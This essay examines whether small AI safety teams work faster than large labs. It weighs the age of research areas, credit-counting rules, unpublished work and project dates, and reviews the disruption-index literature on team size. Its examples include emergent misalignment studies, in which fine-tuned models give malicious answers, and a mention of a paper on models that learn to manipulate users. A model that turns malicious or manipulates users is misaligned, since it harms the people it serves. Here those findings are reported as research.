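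Some follow-up work needed far more resources. In June 2025, four months after the first paper, nine OpenAI researchers published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They produced the effect in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some answers over others. They also trained a tool that splits GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, and found ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. An outside team of any size would have struggled to do this feature analysis, because it requires access to GPT-4o's internal activity.

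Since then researchers have had to do more to make a result convincing. Most early studies asked a model around fifty questions or fewer and had another model grade the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They trained 8 models on 13 harmful datasets, then repeated the training with harmless versions of 12 of those datasets to check that the questions themselves weren't causing the bad answers. This took about 200 training runs. They found that two models with the same overall score could misbehave in quite different ways.

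Some quick results turned out to need these checks. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 good examples were enough to undo the misbehaviour caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments, but traces most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. New explanations also have more competing accounts to address. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has to distinguish its account from several earlier ones, and faults one of them for reporting a similarity without showing how much would arise by chance.

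So the area has probably become harder, at least for anyone trying to explain the effect and not just reproduce it, but its teams have not obviously grown. Nine people wrote the OpenAI paper in June 2025. Askin's team had six members in May 2026, and Domingues's had six in November. In between, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had a team of four for *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites another paper from that year with four authors. Author counts are a rough guide to team size, and five papers are a small sample. Still, if older questions take longer but don't attract larger teams, the age of a question cannot have made small teams look faster than they are within this area. It could still do so in comparisons between this area and older ones, such as adjusting models' behaviour after initial training.

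### Testing the explanation

If small teams look fast only because they work in newer areas, then small and large teams in areas of the same age should be equally fast. A team that stays in one area should also lose its lead over the rest of the field as the area ages, even if it stays at four people.

If small teams' lead shrinks as a research area ages, that is only weak evidence that easy early problems explain the lead, because a real size effect could produce the same pattern. Small groups may choose a direction faster while large groups run agreed tests faster, as experiments by Hu and colleagues weakly suggested. A small team might then have a real advantage in an area's first year that disappears by its third. Comparing teams in areas of the same age is a better test, because a real size effect would still show up, at least in young areas.

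Emergent misalignment offers one rough comparison of this kind. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Imperial College London published a follow-up in June 2025, the same month as OpenAI and four months after the first paper. The Imperial researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and got malicious answers 40% of the time. The timing gives no sign that either the university group or the group inside a large company was slower. But the two projects had different aims, and their publication dates don't show when they began.

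The conference papers could supply many more comparisons, since the count includes each paper's subject and year. It doesn't include team size or how long the work took, so nobody can yet tell whether small teams keep an advantage within an area such as interpretability.

### When being small leads to easier problems

Defenders of small teams can reasonably reply that finding an easy problem before anyone else is part of what small teams do well. Three people can drop their plans for a week to investigate a strange score that a model gave itself. Forty people may find this harder because of their commitments to one another, and a small unexplored question wouldn't keep them all busy. If being small leads a team to new problems, and new problems are quicker to solve, then problem choice is a mediator, and its contribution should be counted as part of the effect of team size on speed.

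*Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015) gives some support to the first step. Large teams' papers covered a much narrower range of subjects than small teams' papers. In physics and astronomy, even single authors, who wrote less than a tenth of the papers, covered a wider range than large teams. But this could also be due to selection, if people who like unexplored problems prefer small groups. Lack of equipment, as at Truthful AI, could matter as well.

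In the made-up example, the effect of team size depends on whether being small leads a team to choose new areas. If a team of four picks new areas for 80% of its projects, it averages 8.4 months per project. If the same team with twenty members would pick them only 40% of the time, it would average 13.2 months. Being small then saves it 4.8 months per project, entirely through the choice of problem. But if the team's leader loves unexplored problems and would pick them 80% of the time with any number of members, the average would be 8.4 months either way, and size would have no effect.

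Comparing only projects in areas of the same age gives an estimated size effect of zero, whether the leader's taste or the team's size led the team to choose a new area. Zero is correct if the reason was taste, but if it was size, the comparison misses the whole effect. An analyst therefore has to find out whether the team would still have chosen new areas if it had grown, which data on areas and headcounts cannot show.

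The order of events helps a little in deciding when to adjust for the age of a research area. Evans started Truthful AI in 2022, and emergent misalignment became a research area in 2025 because of what his team found. The area's newness can't have determined the team's size, so adjusting for it would remove something the team achieved. Later groups joined an existing area. Its age may have influenced both how many people they brought in and how hard their questions were, so a comparison among those groups should adjust for it.

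The right adjustment also depends on the decision. A manager with a particular problem to solve should compare teams on equally new problems to learn which would solve it sooner. A founder who can work on anything should also count the benefit of finding better problems, if being small really helps teams find them. For a funder, a quick result on an easy question may be less valuable than a slow one on a hard question. 80,000 Hours recorded an example of how easy such findings can be. Evans's team discovered, again by accident, that some models begin to act as if they live in the 19th century after training on about 200 old-fashioned bird names. In a count of finished projects, this finding and a defence that works would each count as one.

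### Better tools over time

The year a project was done can also distort the comparison, because AI increasingly helps with the research. Gleave wrote in *AI in 2025* that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, improved dramatically that year. Many small teams are new and have always had such tools, while an older lab's record includes projects from before the tools existed.

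Suppose projects took teams of every size 12 months until the end of 2024 and have taken 8 months since. A lab that did one project a year from 2021 to 2026 averages 10.7 months per project. A team that started in 2025 averages 8 months, so it appears to take 25% less time, although the lab now works just as fast. Comparing only projects that began in the same few months would remove this error, but not differences in access to tools, since a company that builds coding agents can use them before anyone else.

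Better tools could also change how team size affects speed. If agents take over work that used to need eight more people, a team of four gets the benefits of a larger group without the meetings. But if the agents produce more results than four people can check, the larger team gains instead. Either way, a comparison of projects from 2022 may not hold for a team that starts today.

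## How output is counted and who gets the credit

Many AI safety papers have authors from several organisations, so anyone comparing small and large teams has to choose a rule for assigning credit. The same papers can put a small group ahead of a large lab under one rule and behind it under another.

The 2026 count of safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences is an example. Its compilers searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for the names of known safety organisations. A language model then checked the matches and picked the organisation that had presumably led the work. By that rule, MATS, a training programme, comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If every organisation with an author on a paper gets credit for it, the big companies dominate. Google DeepMind then has 107 papers,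 65 more than under the first rule, while OpenAI has 74 and Anthropic 51.

The first ranking is stricter with companies than with other organisations. A company is credited with a paper only if its authors led it, so a paper with one Google DeepMind researcher among several university authors isn't credited to Google DeepMind. A training programme is credited even if the authors only thank it in the acknowledgements. The compilers admit that they were deliberately lax with non-companies, and that they credited Mila with some papers its members had only co-authored or mentored. They add that the shares of Anthropic and Google DeepMind would rise significantly if secondary authors counted too. Seven more papers would have put Google DeepMind first.

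MATS, which ranked first, isn't a small team either. By its own account, the programme had about 80 fellows and 40 mentors in early 2025. Many of their projects probably involved only a few people, but the ranking combines them all. It also leaves out most of the field's papers, because the compilers could link only about 600 of some 2,300 to any organisation or funder on their list.

### One paper under four rules

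Suppose three people from a small group write a paper with two researchers from a large lab and a mentor from a university. The group leads the work. Its members spend 600 hours each on the paper, the lab researchers 540 each and the mentor 120, or 3,000 hours in total. Four possible rules divide the credit like this:

| Rule | Small group | Lab | Mentor's university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead organisation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
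| Any affiliation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares for each author | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Share of hours worked | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Now suppose that the small group has three staff and produces two papers like this in a year. The lab's safety team has twelve people, who help with both papers and write six more on their own. Output per person is then:

| Rule | Small group | Lab | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
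| Lead organisation | 0.67 | 0.50 | Small group 33% ahead |
| Any affiliation | 0.67 | 0.67 | Equal |
| Equal shares for each author | 0.33 | 0.56 | Lab 67% ahead |
| Share of hours worked | 0.40 | 0.56 | Lab 40% ahead |

The group's lead under the first rule comes from the lab's 2,160 hours of help, for which the lab gets nothing.

If every organisation gets full credit for a paper, joint papers are counted several times. For this reason, *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012), which describes a worldwide ranking of universities, favours splitting the credit. Organisations may prefer to claim full credit when they describe their own work. Mila (2026) listed 82 papers at that year's ICML conference, on all subjects, that had at least one author from the institute. If all their co-authors' institutions published similar lists, the totals would add up to more papers than the conference accepted.

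Credit for a paper can be split among its authors or among their organisations. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) describes a paper with nine authors from one organisation and one from another. Equal shares for organisations give each half the credit, while equal shares for authors give the first organisation 0.9 and the second 0.1. A small group that lends one person to a lab's big project would therefore get much more credit if it were split by organisation. In another example, an organisation appears on a five-author paper only because one author has a second affiliation there. Depending on the counting rule, that organisation gets anything from no credit to credit for the whole paper.

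Dividing credit by hours measures effort rather than contribution, though it seems the fairest basis. The mentor in the example may have suggested the question that made the paper worth writing, but gets 4% of the credit. The rule also credits everyone on a joint paper at the same rate, one paper per 3,000 hours, so it can't show whether the group's members got more done per hour than the lab's.

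The choice of counting rule has changed conclusions in research on scientists generally. *The impact of research collaboration on scientific productivity* found that scientists with more collaborators published significantly more papers. When credit for each paper was split equally among its authors, the number of collaborators no longer predicted output. This may be because the two methods measure different things. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes that full credit can be seen as measuring participation and split credit as measuring contribution.

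*Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970* (Gauffriau, 2020) identifies 32 counting methods. In an earlier sample of 99 studies, the choice of method could affect the results of two thirds, yet many such studies don't justify their choice. Sometimes the choice matters little. Across the 500 universities in the Leiden Ranking, the share of papers that were highly cited was nearly the same whether credit for joint papers was full or split (a correlation of 0.97). But this may not hold for total output, or for safety groups, which have far fewer papers than universities and for which two joint papers can be a whole year's work.

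Splitting the credit is usually better for a funder interested in output per person, since the shares add up to the number of papers that exist. It doesn't help with speed, because if the invented paper took eight months, it took eight months for all three organisations. For speed, the number of people on the team matters. Six people worked on this paper, which is too many for a small team as defined here, but someone who counted only the lead organisation's people would call it a team of three and treat the eight months as evidence about small teams.

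### Help from people on other payrolls

Small groups also get help from people who aren't counted as staff. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, fellows do full-time research with a mentor for 10 to 12 weeks and can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. About 80% of recent applicants got the extension. Suppose a three-person group mentors four fellows for ten weeks and then for a six-month extension, which adds about 2.8 person-years of work. If they produce four papers together that year, the group's output is 1.3 papers per person when only staff are counted, but about 0.7 per person-year when the fellows' time is included.

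In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, the contractor who tried to count the field's staff for MATS describes related problems. One person held senior positions at four organisations, so adding up their staff lists would count that person four times. Staff lists may also omit contractors, and none included the contractor who did the count. One non-profit manages research expenses for 26 groups, so those groups presumably need fewer administrators of their own.

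Free computing power doesn't show up in staff numbers either. Anthropic's fellowship provides $15,000 a month for computing. At that rate, a year of computing costs $180,000, enough to hire another researcher in many places. Two groups' output per person can't be compared fairly without noting whether only one of them pays for its own computing.

### Work that never becomes a conference paper

Much of the safety work at large companies goes into products and internal tools. Suppose a lab has 40 safety staff, of whom 30 build safeguards for its products and publish nothing, while the other ten publish five papers a year between them. A non-profit with four researchers publishes two papers a year. If we count all safety staff, the lab publishes 0.125 papers per person and the non-profit 0.5, so the non-profit looks four times as productive. If we count only the people who do research for publication,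 both publish 0.5 papers per person.

The second comparison is better, but it is easy to abuse. If another ten people at the lab had spent the year on research that came to nothing, they should be counted too, and the lab's rate would be 0.25. Outsiders can rarely tell these people from the ones who build safeguards, because neither group publishes.

Surveys of the field have the same limitation. Arb Research used only public information for its annual review and acknowledged that the review mostly captured work on problems "you can write a paper on already". Counts can also miss work that companies have published. A commenter on *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a review by the policy think tank IAPS, complained that it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers.

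The conference count covers only papers at the main conferences, which accept 20 to 30% of submissions. It leaves out rejected papers, blog posts, technical reports and papers at the smaller workshops held alongside the conferences. For example, MATS lists a workshop paper on models that learn to manipulate their users among the notable results of its summer 2024 programme. The count would include that work only if a main conference also accepted it. Small non-profits and large labs both publish outside conferences, and nobody seems to have measured whose output the count understates more.

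Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has about 50 employees, is an extreme case because its output in a count of papers is zero. By mid-November 2026, 29 months after its founding, it had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). The posts in SSI's *Updates* (2025) are about fundraising and a change of chief executive. Yet the company had raised more than $7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

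The zero doesn't show that Safe Superintelligence is slow. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in the company after getting "rare access" to its research, which Sutskever called "worthy of scaling up". So at least one technically knowledgeable outsider saw the work and was willing to fund more of it. But NVIDIA isn't neutral, because it makes the chips that the company will use, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that chip purchases would probably repay the investment. Rumours are no better as evidence. In August one investor expected the company's first model within days, but no release followed.

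Safe Superintelligence describes itself as having "one goal and one product", so it may have nothing to release halfway through, even if the work is going to plan. An outsider can record only that its project has taken at least 29 months and isn't finished. Leaving it out of an average could make organisations of its size look faster than they are, and counting it as a failure could make them look worse than they are. The same goes for a three-person group that has released nothing for a year.

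### When a project starts and ends

Papers have a publication date, but almost none include a start date, and even the people involved may disagree about when the work began. Suppose two colleagues first discuss an idea in January. They try a small experiment in April, and one of them starts working on it full-time in June. Other researchers begin to use the result in November, the paper goes online the next January, and a conference presents it in July. The project took between five and eighteen months, depending on which start and end dates one picks.

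This matters more because teams pick different dates. A lab where managers have to approve new projects may have a record of the first discussion in January, while a small group may remember only the day in June when somebody began full-time. Counting from those dates to the online paper gives 12 months for the lab and 7 for the small group, although both projects followed the same timetable. The publication date can also make a company look slower than it was, if its own engineers used the result for months before the company published it.

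Training programmes are a partial exception, because they publish their dates. The winter 2025 research phase at MATS ran from January to March, but 87 people had already applied to be mentors, and some of them had probably been thinking about their questions for months. Work can also continue after the official end. A ten-week project followed by the usual two-week gap and a twelve-month extension takes about 15 months.

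Without start dates, people tend to judge speed by how often a team publishes. A standard result about queues, Little's law, shows what else they need to know. Over a long period,

average time per project = projects under way ÷ projects finished per year

Truthful AI's six projects in about a year and a half come to about four a year. If the group and its collaborators worked on one project at a time, each took about three months. If they usually had four under way, each took about a year. A lab that finishes twenty projects a year with ten under way takes six months per project, which is slower than Truthful AI in the first case and twice as fast in the second. Using the formula requires a count of every project under way, including those the team later drops, and teams rarely publish that either.

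### Results that need correcting

A paper counts towards a team's output as soon as it comes out, and it still counts if the result turns out to be wrong. Counting papers this way favours teams that publish early and check less, whatever their size.

Suppose one team publishes after four months and another after six. The first team's result has a 50% chance of containing a serious error, and the second team's has a 10% chance. Finding and fixing such an error takes six more months. The first team publishes earlier, but its average time to a result that other people can rely on is 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 months, compared with 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.6 months for the second team.

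Other researchers often correct a team's results. For example, a later study cast doubt on quick recoveries from emergent misalignment like the one OpenAI researchers had reported. The two studies count equally in a tally of papers, even though the second made the first easier to interpret. A team that privately repeated an experiment and saved its colleagues from building on a mistake would get no credit in such a tally.

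If a small team publishes a mistaken result in four months and a large team takes six months to correct it, a count of papers shows one from each team, and the small team looks faster. Weighting papers by citations doesn't solve this, because researchers also cite papers to correct them. More elaborate citation measures, such as the disruption index, have other flaws.

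## Studies of team size across millions of scientific papers

The claim that small teams do more original work rests mainly on studies of tens of millions of scientific papers. That is too many to read, so researchers judge originality from citation patterns. With this much data, they can also follow the same people as they move between small and large teams, which helps show how much of a small team's record is due to its members rather than its size.

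### The disruption index

The usual measure is the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith proposed for patents in 2017. If a paper replaces the work it drew on, later researchers will tend to cite the paper and ignore its references. If it extends that work, they will tend to cite both. The index is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

where nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and nₖ is the number that cite at least one reference but not the paper.

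Suppose paper P has two references, A and B, and ten later papers cite at least one of the three. Five cite only P, two cite P and A, two cite only A, and one cites only B. Then nᵢ is 5, nⱼ is 2 and nₖ is 3, so D = (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3. The index would be 1 if all ten cited only P, and −1 if all ten cited P together with A or B.

A good paper can have a low disruption score. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, compared two famous physics papers with about the same number of citations. One launched a new line of research and scores 0.86, in the top 1%. The other reported that sodium gas had entered a new state of matter, which Bose and Einstein had predicted decades earlier. It helped win a Nobel Prize but scores −0.58, in the bottom 3%, because people who cite it nearly always cite the earlier work too. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in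 *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, argue that the index mostly measures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference.

Most papers score very close to zero. In the 2019 data, the average review article scored −0.0009, and the average original article that those reviews cited scored 0.0008. On a scale from −1 to 1, the difference is only 0.0017, but it spans the 46th to the 77th percentile. A gap between small and large teams can therefore look large in percentiles and negligible in raw scores.

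### Small teams disrupt and large teams develop

Wu and his colleagues, including James Evans, calculated the index for 24 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014. Solo papers ranked among the 5% most disruptive 8.6% of the time, compared with 1.4% for papers with ten authors. Disruptiveness declined similarly with team size in patents and software projects. Large teams did better on citations, and ten-author papers were 50% more likely than average to be among the 5% most cited.

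The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. The only consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences and the database covered only journals. Most AI safety papers appear at machine-learning conferences or online, so the main result comes from fields that publish differently. Computer science, the closest field in the data, didn't show the pattern.

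The study also left out the third of articles that nobody had cited, because the index can't be calculated without citations. This probably overstates how often solo authors write disruptive papers. In a different database, Junming Huang and Yu Xie report in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that 39.0% of solo papers had no citations, against 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors. If the same shares held in the 2019 data and uncited papers counted as not disruptive, the share of highly disruptive papers would fall from 8.6% to about 5.2% for solo authors and from 1.4% to about 1.2% for teams of ten. Solo authors would then be about four times as likely to write such a paper, instead of six. This is survivorship bias again, but here it is too small to explain the gap.

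The same study has a less famous result that matters more to funders. Small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among 477,702 articles that acknowledged money from major government agencies. Wu and colleagues suggested that reviewers may choose safe proposals, that applicants may write safe proposals because they expect this, or that teams may feel bound to a plan once funded. Many small AI safety groups also depend on grants, though their funders may tolerate more risk than government agencies do.

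### Comparing researchers with themselves

People who write alone may differ from people who join large teams, so Wu and colleagues also adjusted for publication year, topic and author. The adjustment for author uses author fixed effects. The idea is to give each researcher i a constant, αᵢ, which stands for everything about that person that stays the same from paper to paper:

score = αᵢ + β × number of authors + other influences

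β is the change in score that goes with one more author. To estimate it without knowing anyone's αᵢ, the analyst first works out each researcher's average team size and average score, then subtracts these averages from that researcher's papers. The constant disappears, because it is the same in every paper and in the average. Finally, the analyst fits one line through the differences from everybody's papers.

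In this made-up example, Ana usually works in small teams and Ben in large ones:

| Paper | Authors | Disruption percentile | Authors, compared with own average | Percentile, compared with own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's first | 2 | 70 | −1 | +1 |
| Ana's second | 4 | 68 | +1 | −1 |
| Ben's first | 8 | 48 | −1 | +1 |
| Ben's second | 10 | 46 | +1 | −1 |

A line through the original figures falls by 3.4 percentiles for each additional author, compared with only 1 for a line through the last two columns. The other 2.4 came from comparing Ana with Ben. Someone who always works in teams of the same size adds nothing to the second estimate, because their papers can't show what changes with team size.

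An early version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), applied this method to about two million papers by 88,863 researchers with Google Scholar profiles. Each additional author was associated with a drop of 0.00027 in the index when the analysis ignored who wrote each paper, and a drop of 0.00018 when it compared papers by the same researcher. About a third of the difference came from different kinds of scientists working in teams of different sizes, and the rest remained when the same person changed team size. At the second rate, nine more authors would lower a paper's score by about 0.0016, roughly the gap between the average original article and the average review.

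The 2019 version used 38 million researchers and again found that disruption fell with team size. In a database that large, it is hard to tell apart people with the same name. In a check against verified profiles, the matching had a precision of 78%, so roughly a fifth of the matches were wrong. When the database merges two people into one, some of the comparison is again between different researchers.

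### What author fixed effects leave in

Author fixed effects remove only what stays constant about a researcher, who may take different projects to different teams. Suppose a researcher's exploratory papers land at the 80th percentile of disruption and her follow-up papers at the 50th, whatever the size of the team. If 90% of her papers with two colleagues are exploratory, but only 20% of her papers with nine colleagues are, the first group will average 77 and the second 56. A comparison using author fixed effects would show a gap of 21 percentile points, even though team size has no effect on how disruptive any of her projects are.

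Adjusting for topic helps only if the topics are narrow enough to separate the two kinds of project. The main analysis in 2019 used ten broad fields. The 2017 preprint classified papers more precisely, by the words in their titles and abstracts, and the fall was still 0.00017 per author. But an exploratory paper and a follow-up on the same subject can use similar words, and according to the preprint, the adjustment may miss detailed differences between an author's projects. A very precise adjustment could also remove part of the effect of team size, if working in a small team led the researcher to choose the exploratory project.

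Comparing a researcher's small-team papers with her large-team papers doesn't control for differences in her colleagues. If she writes the small-team papers with the two best people she knows and the large-team papers with whoever is on the grant, the effect of her colleagues' ability will look like an effect of team size. Career stage can also distort the comparison. If researchers become more cautious with age and also join larger teams, comparing their early papers with their late ones would make large teams look less original.

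Wu and colleagues concluded that team size itself seems to cause most of the difference. The figures support a weaker claim, that most of the difference remains after controlling for each researcher's lasting traits.

### Longer reference lists

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) challenged the index itself. In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, they pointed out that a longer reference list pushes the score towards zero. Suppose that P in the earlier example had also cited C, a famous paper. One of the five papers that cited only P also cites C, and ten other papers cite C but not P. Now nᵢ is 4, nⱼ is 3 and nₖ is 13, so the score falls from 0.3 to 0.05, even though P's content and the seven papers that cite it are the same as before.

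The average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. Teams grew over the same period, and larger teams tend to cite more references. The index could therefore fall with team size even if large teams were just as original as small ones. When Petersen and his colleagues adjusted for year, references and citations in 3 million papers, the index rose with team size instead of falling. Going from one author to ten was associated with a rise of about 0.01, while going from 5 references to 50 was associated with a fall of about 0.06.

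A follow-up, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024), tests how the number of references affects a paper's disruption score. From 2011, the journal *PNAS* published some of its articles in a longer, online-only format. These articles had 57 references on average instead of 41 but were otherwise very similar. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

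The follow-up also examined 7.8 million papers from 1,000 journals. Papers with 25 authors scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than papers with two, a difference Petersen and colleagues considered noise. They criticised Wu and colleagues for reporting percentiles, which make small differences in the index look large. They also objected to comparing papers from different eras. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96 and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017, but the first had two authors and 6 references, and the second had more than 200 authors and 452 references.

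### Waiting for citations

Petersen and colleagues had counted only citations from a paper's first five years. Lin and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on team size, reran the same model and got the same positive result for a five-year window. With windows of ten years or more, the result turned negative again. Their explanation was that a five-year window misses many citations to small teams' papers, which take longer to win recognition.

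Their main comparison used papers from 2015 for the five-year window and papers from 2000 for the twenty-year window, so the two groups differed in publication year as well as length of follow-up. But they found nearly the same reversal when they compared early and later scores for the same 676,831 papers from 2005.

If ten years is the minimum, the index is of little use for AI safety now, because most of the field's conference papers are less than two years old. The first paper on emergent misalignment, for example, won't have a ten-year score until 2035.

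### Running all the plausible models

By this point two groups had analysed similar data and reached opposite conclusions. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025) investigated which choices of method were responsible. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every combination of defensible choices instead of reporting only the model they prefer. This one combined five versions of the index, four citation windows and four yes-or-no choices: whether to adjust for citations, for the number of references and for author fixed effects, and whether to exclude papers with extreme numbers of citations or references. That makes 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 320 models.

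The five versions of the index differ in how many of a paper's references a later paper must also cite to count in nⱼ. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) explains that a disruptive paper may still cite a few works so famous that nearly everyone in the field cites them. Requiring more shared references, up to five, reduces this problem.

Leibel and Bornmann applied all 320 models to 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in biology and medicine, for which they had complete reference lists. Wu and colleagues' method gave a fall of 0.024 standard deviations per additional author, while Petersen and colleagues' method gave a rise of 0.006. Because the data were the same, the difference in methods was enough to produce the disagreement. Of the 320 models, 222 showed a statistically significant fall, 38 showed a significant rise, and 60 showed no significant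 effect.

The choice of citation window, which Lin and colleagues had blamed, made little difference here. Longer windows even moved the estimate slightly in favour of large teams, on average. The version of the index, the adjustment for citations, and author fixed effects all changed the estimate more.

Adding author fixed effects moved the estimate by 0.0075 standard deviations per author in favour of small teams. If small teams looked original because original people joined them, the estimate should have moved the other way. In the 2017 preprint, comparing researchers with themselves reduced the small-team advantage by a third. This difference may be partly because Leibel and Bornmann's fixed-effects models count a paper once for each author in the sample, which gives large teams' papers more weight. Together, the two results leave the direction of the selection effect uncertain, even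 with data on millions of researchers.

Leibel and Bornmann then dropped the models they considered hard to defend, keeping only those that used author fixed effects, adjusted for citations and followed papers for at least ten years. They kept models both with and without an adjustment for the number of references, because citing fewer references could be a distortion to correct for or a real part of how small teams work. Of the 60 remaining models, 58 showed a significant fall in disruption as team size increased, and none showed a significant rise.

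Scores fell by an average of 0.0091 standard deviations per additional author, so a paper with seven authors would score about 0.05 standard deviations lower than one with two. By comparison, the gap between a typical researcher and one at the 90th percentile was 0.30 standard deviations. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that, for practical purposes, small and large teams contribute about equally to disruptive work.

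This effect looks much smaller than the one in the original study mostly because the units differ. One standard deviation in Leibel and Bornmann's sample was about 0.014 points on the index, so their average fall is about 0.00012 points per author, compared with 0.00018 in the 2017 preprint. The estimates come from different samples, but they are close enough to suggest that the two sides disagree less about the size of the average effect than about whether it matters.

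The effect could also be larger among the most disruptive papers than it is on average. The highest score in Leibel and Bornmann's sample was 68 standard deviations above the mean, so the scores are far from normally distributed, and a difference in averages is little guide to the extremes. The 60 models didn't test the original comparison of 8.6% with 1.4%, which would matter more to someone who funds research in the hope of a few breakthroughs, if it survives the other objections.

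Agreement among 60 models also does not show that team size is the cause. All of them compare each researcher's work across teams of different sizes, so if people take their exploratory projects to small teams, that choice will appear in all 60 as an effect of size. Leibel and Bornmann make a similar point about countries and institutions. Small teams may be more common where policy supports risky research, and none of the studies rules that out.

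### One reference at a time

In October 2026 Huang and Xie revisited the question using 47 million papers. They found that the average score drops steeply as reference lists lengthen, up to about 30 references, and then levels off near zero. To see how much of the drop was mechanical, they shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number of citations each paper gave and received almost unchanged. About 85% of the drop remained, even though shuffling destroys any information about which papers displaced others.

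They then deleted references at random from papers with several authors until the reference lists were as short as those of solo papers, and recalculated the index. Disruption now rose with team size for every citation window from two to thirty years, so the length of the window can't explain this reversal.

However, the deletion makes a paper that loses sources look more independent than it was. A paper that lost 18 of its 30 sources still drew on all 30. In the example, deleting C would raise P's score from 0.05 back to 0.3. Since the solo papers lost nothing, the procedure could favour large teams. Huang and Xie call it a diagnostic, not a way to identify causes.

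Their second method, which avoids deletion, calculates the index separately for each reference, as if the paper had cited nothing else, and averages the results. Average disruption on this one-reference index rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. It rose with team size in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

Huang and Xie tested both indices on six lists of important work, including papers that won Nobel Prizes. For each list, they calculated how often a randomly chosen paper from it would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. With the one-reference index, the listed paper scored higher 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the list. With the standard index, the range was 26% to 79%, and two lists fell below the 50% expected by chance.

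Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, that the new index rates almost every important paper as disruptive. It gives obscure references the same weight as famous ones, and a paper nearly always looks disruptive when compared with a reference that few people cite. The sodium paper scores 0.61 on the new index, although it followed up another group's success with rubidium. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the standard index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

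The small network from earlier shows both problems. The last row adds three references that no later paper cites:

| P's references | Standard index | One-reference index |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A, B and the famous C | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| A, B, C and three obscure papers | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Citing a famous paper sharply lowers a paper's score on the standard index, and citing obscure papers raises its score on the new one. If large teams cite more of both, the standard index will understate how disruptive their work is and the new one will overstate it. Huang and Xie also defined a version that gives well-cited references more weight, which might reduce the overstatement, but they didn't report how it varies with team size.

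Lin and her co-authors also compared papers with equal numbers of references, which seems fairer than deleting any. Papers with several authors, especially those with ten or more, were more likely than solo papers to be among the 5% with the lowest standard scores. This supports the claim that large teams do more work that builds strongly on earlier results. It doesn't show that small teams write more of the most disruptive papers, because solo papers could instead be more common in the middle of the range.

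The two groups even disagree about whether the standard index depends on the number of references. Lin and her co-authors find no consistent trend among papers with the same number of authors, while Huang and Xie find a steep fall. Both groups used the same database but selected papers differently.

Huang and Xie say that the pattern could come from the choice of topic, resources or who joins large collaborations, and they don't claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive. They also didn't compare the same researchers' work in teams of different sizes. The newest result in favour of large teams is therefore less protected against selection than the older results in favour of small ones, though Huang and Xie treat reference lists more thoroughly.

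### Disruption is not speed

On balance, the studies suggest that small teams' papers are at most slightly more disruptive on average, and even that difference depends on which index is used. Supporters of small safety teams could still argue that a slight advantage in originality is worth having, but it would not make the teams work faster.

A paper that took four months can have the same disruption score as one that took four years. Large teams' papers attract citations sooner, but that reflects how quickly readers respond, not how quickly the team worked.

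The studies don't measure output per person either. If every author spent the same amount of time on each paper, ten people working alone would write ten papers in the time a team of ten wrote one, and the solo authors would produce about sixty times as many highly disruptive papers. But someone may spend a year on a solo paper and two weeks on a joint one. If all ten co-authors spent two weeks, the joint paper took less than half as much work as the solo paper. Without data on hours worked, nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth.

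The standard index may also be a poor guide to originality in computer science, the field closest to AI safety. One of Huang and Xie's six lists contains computer science papers that won awards for lasting influence, many of them from conferences. The standard index ranked these above ordinary papers only 55% of the time. For papers by Turing Award winners, the figure was 79%, but that list had only 38 usable papers.

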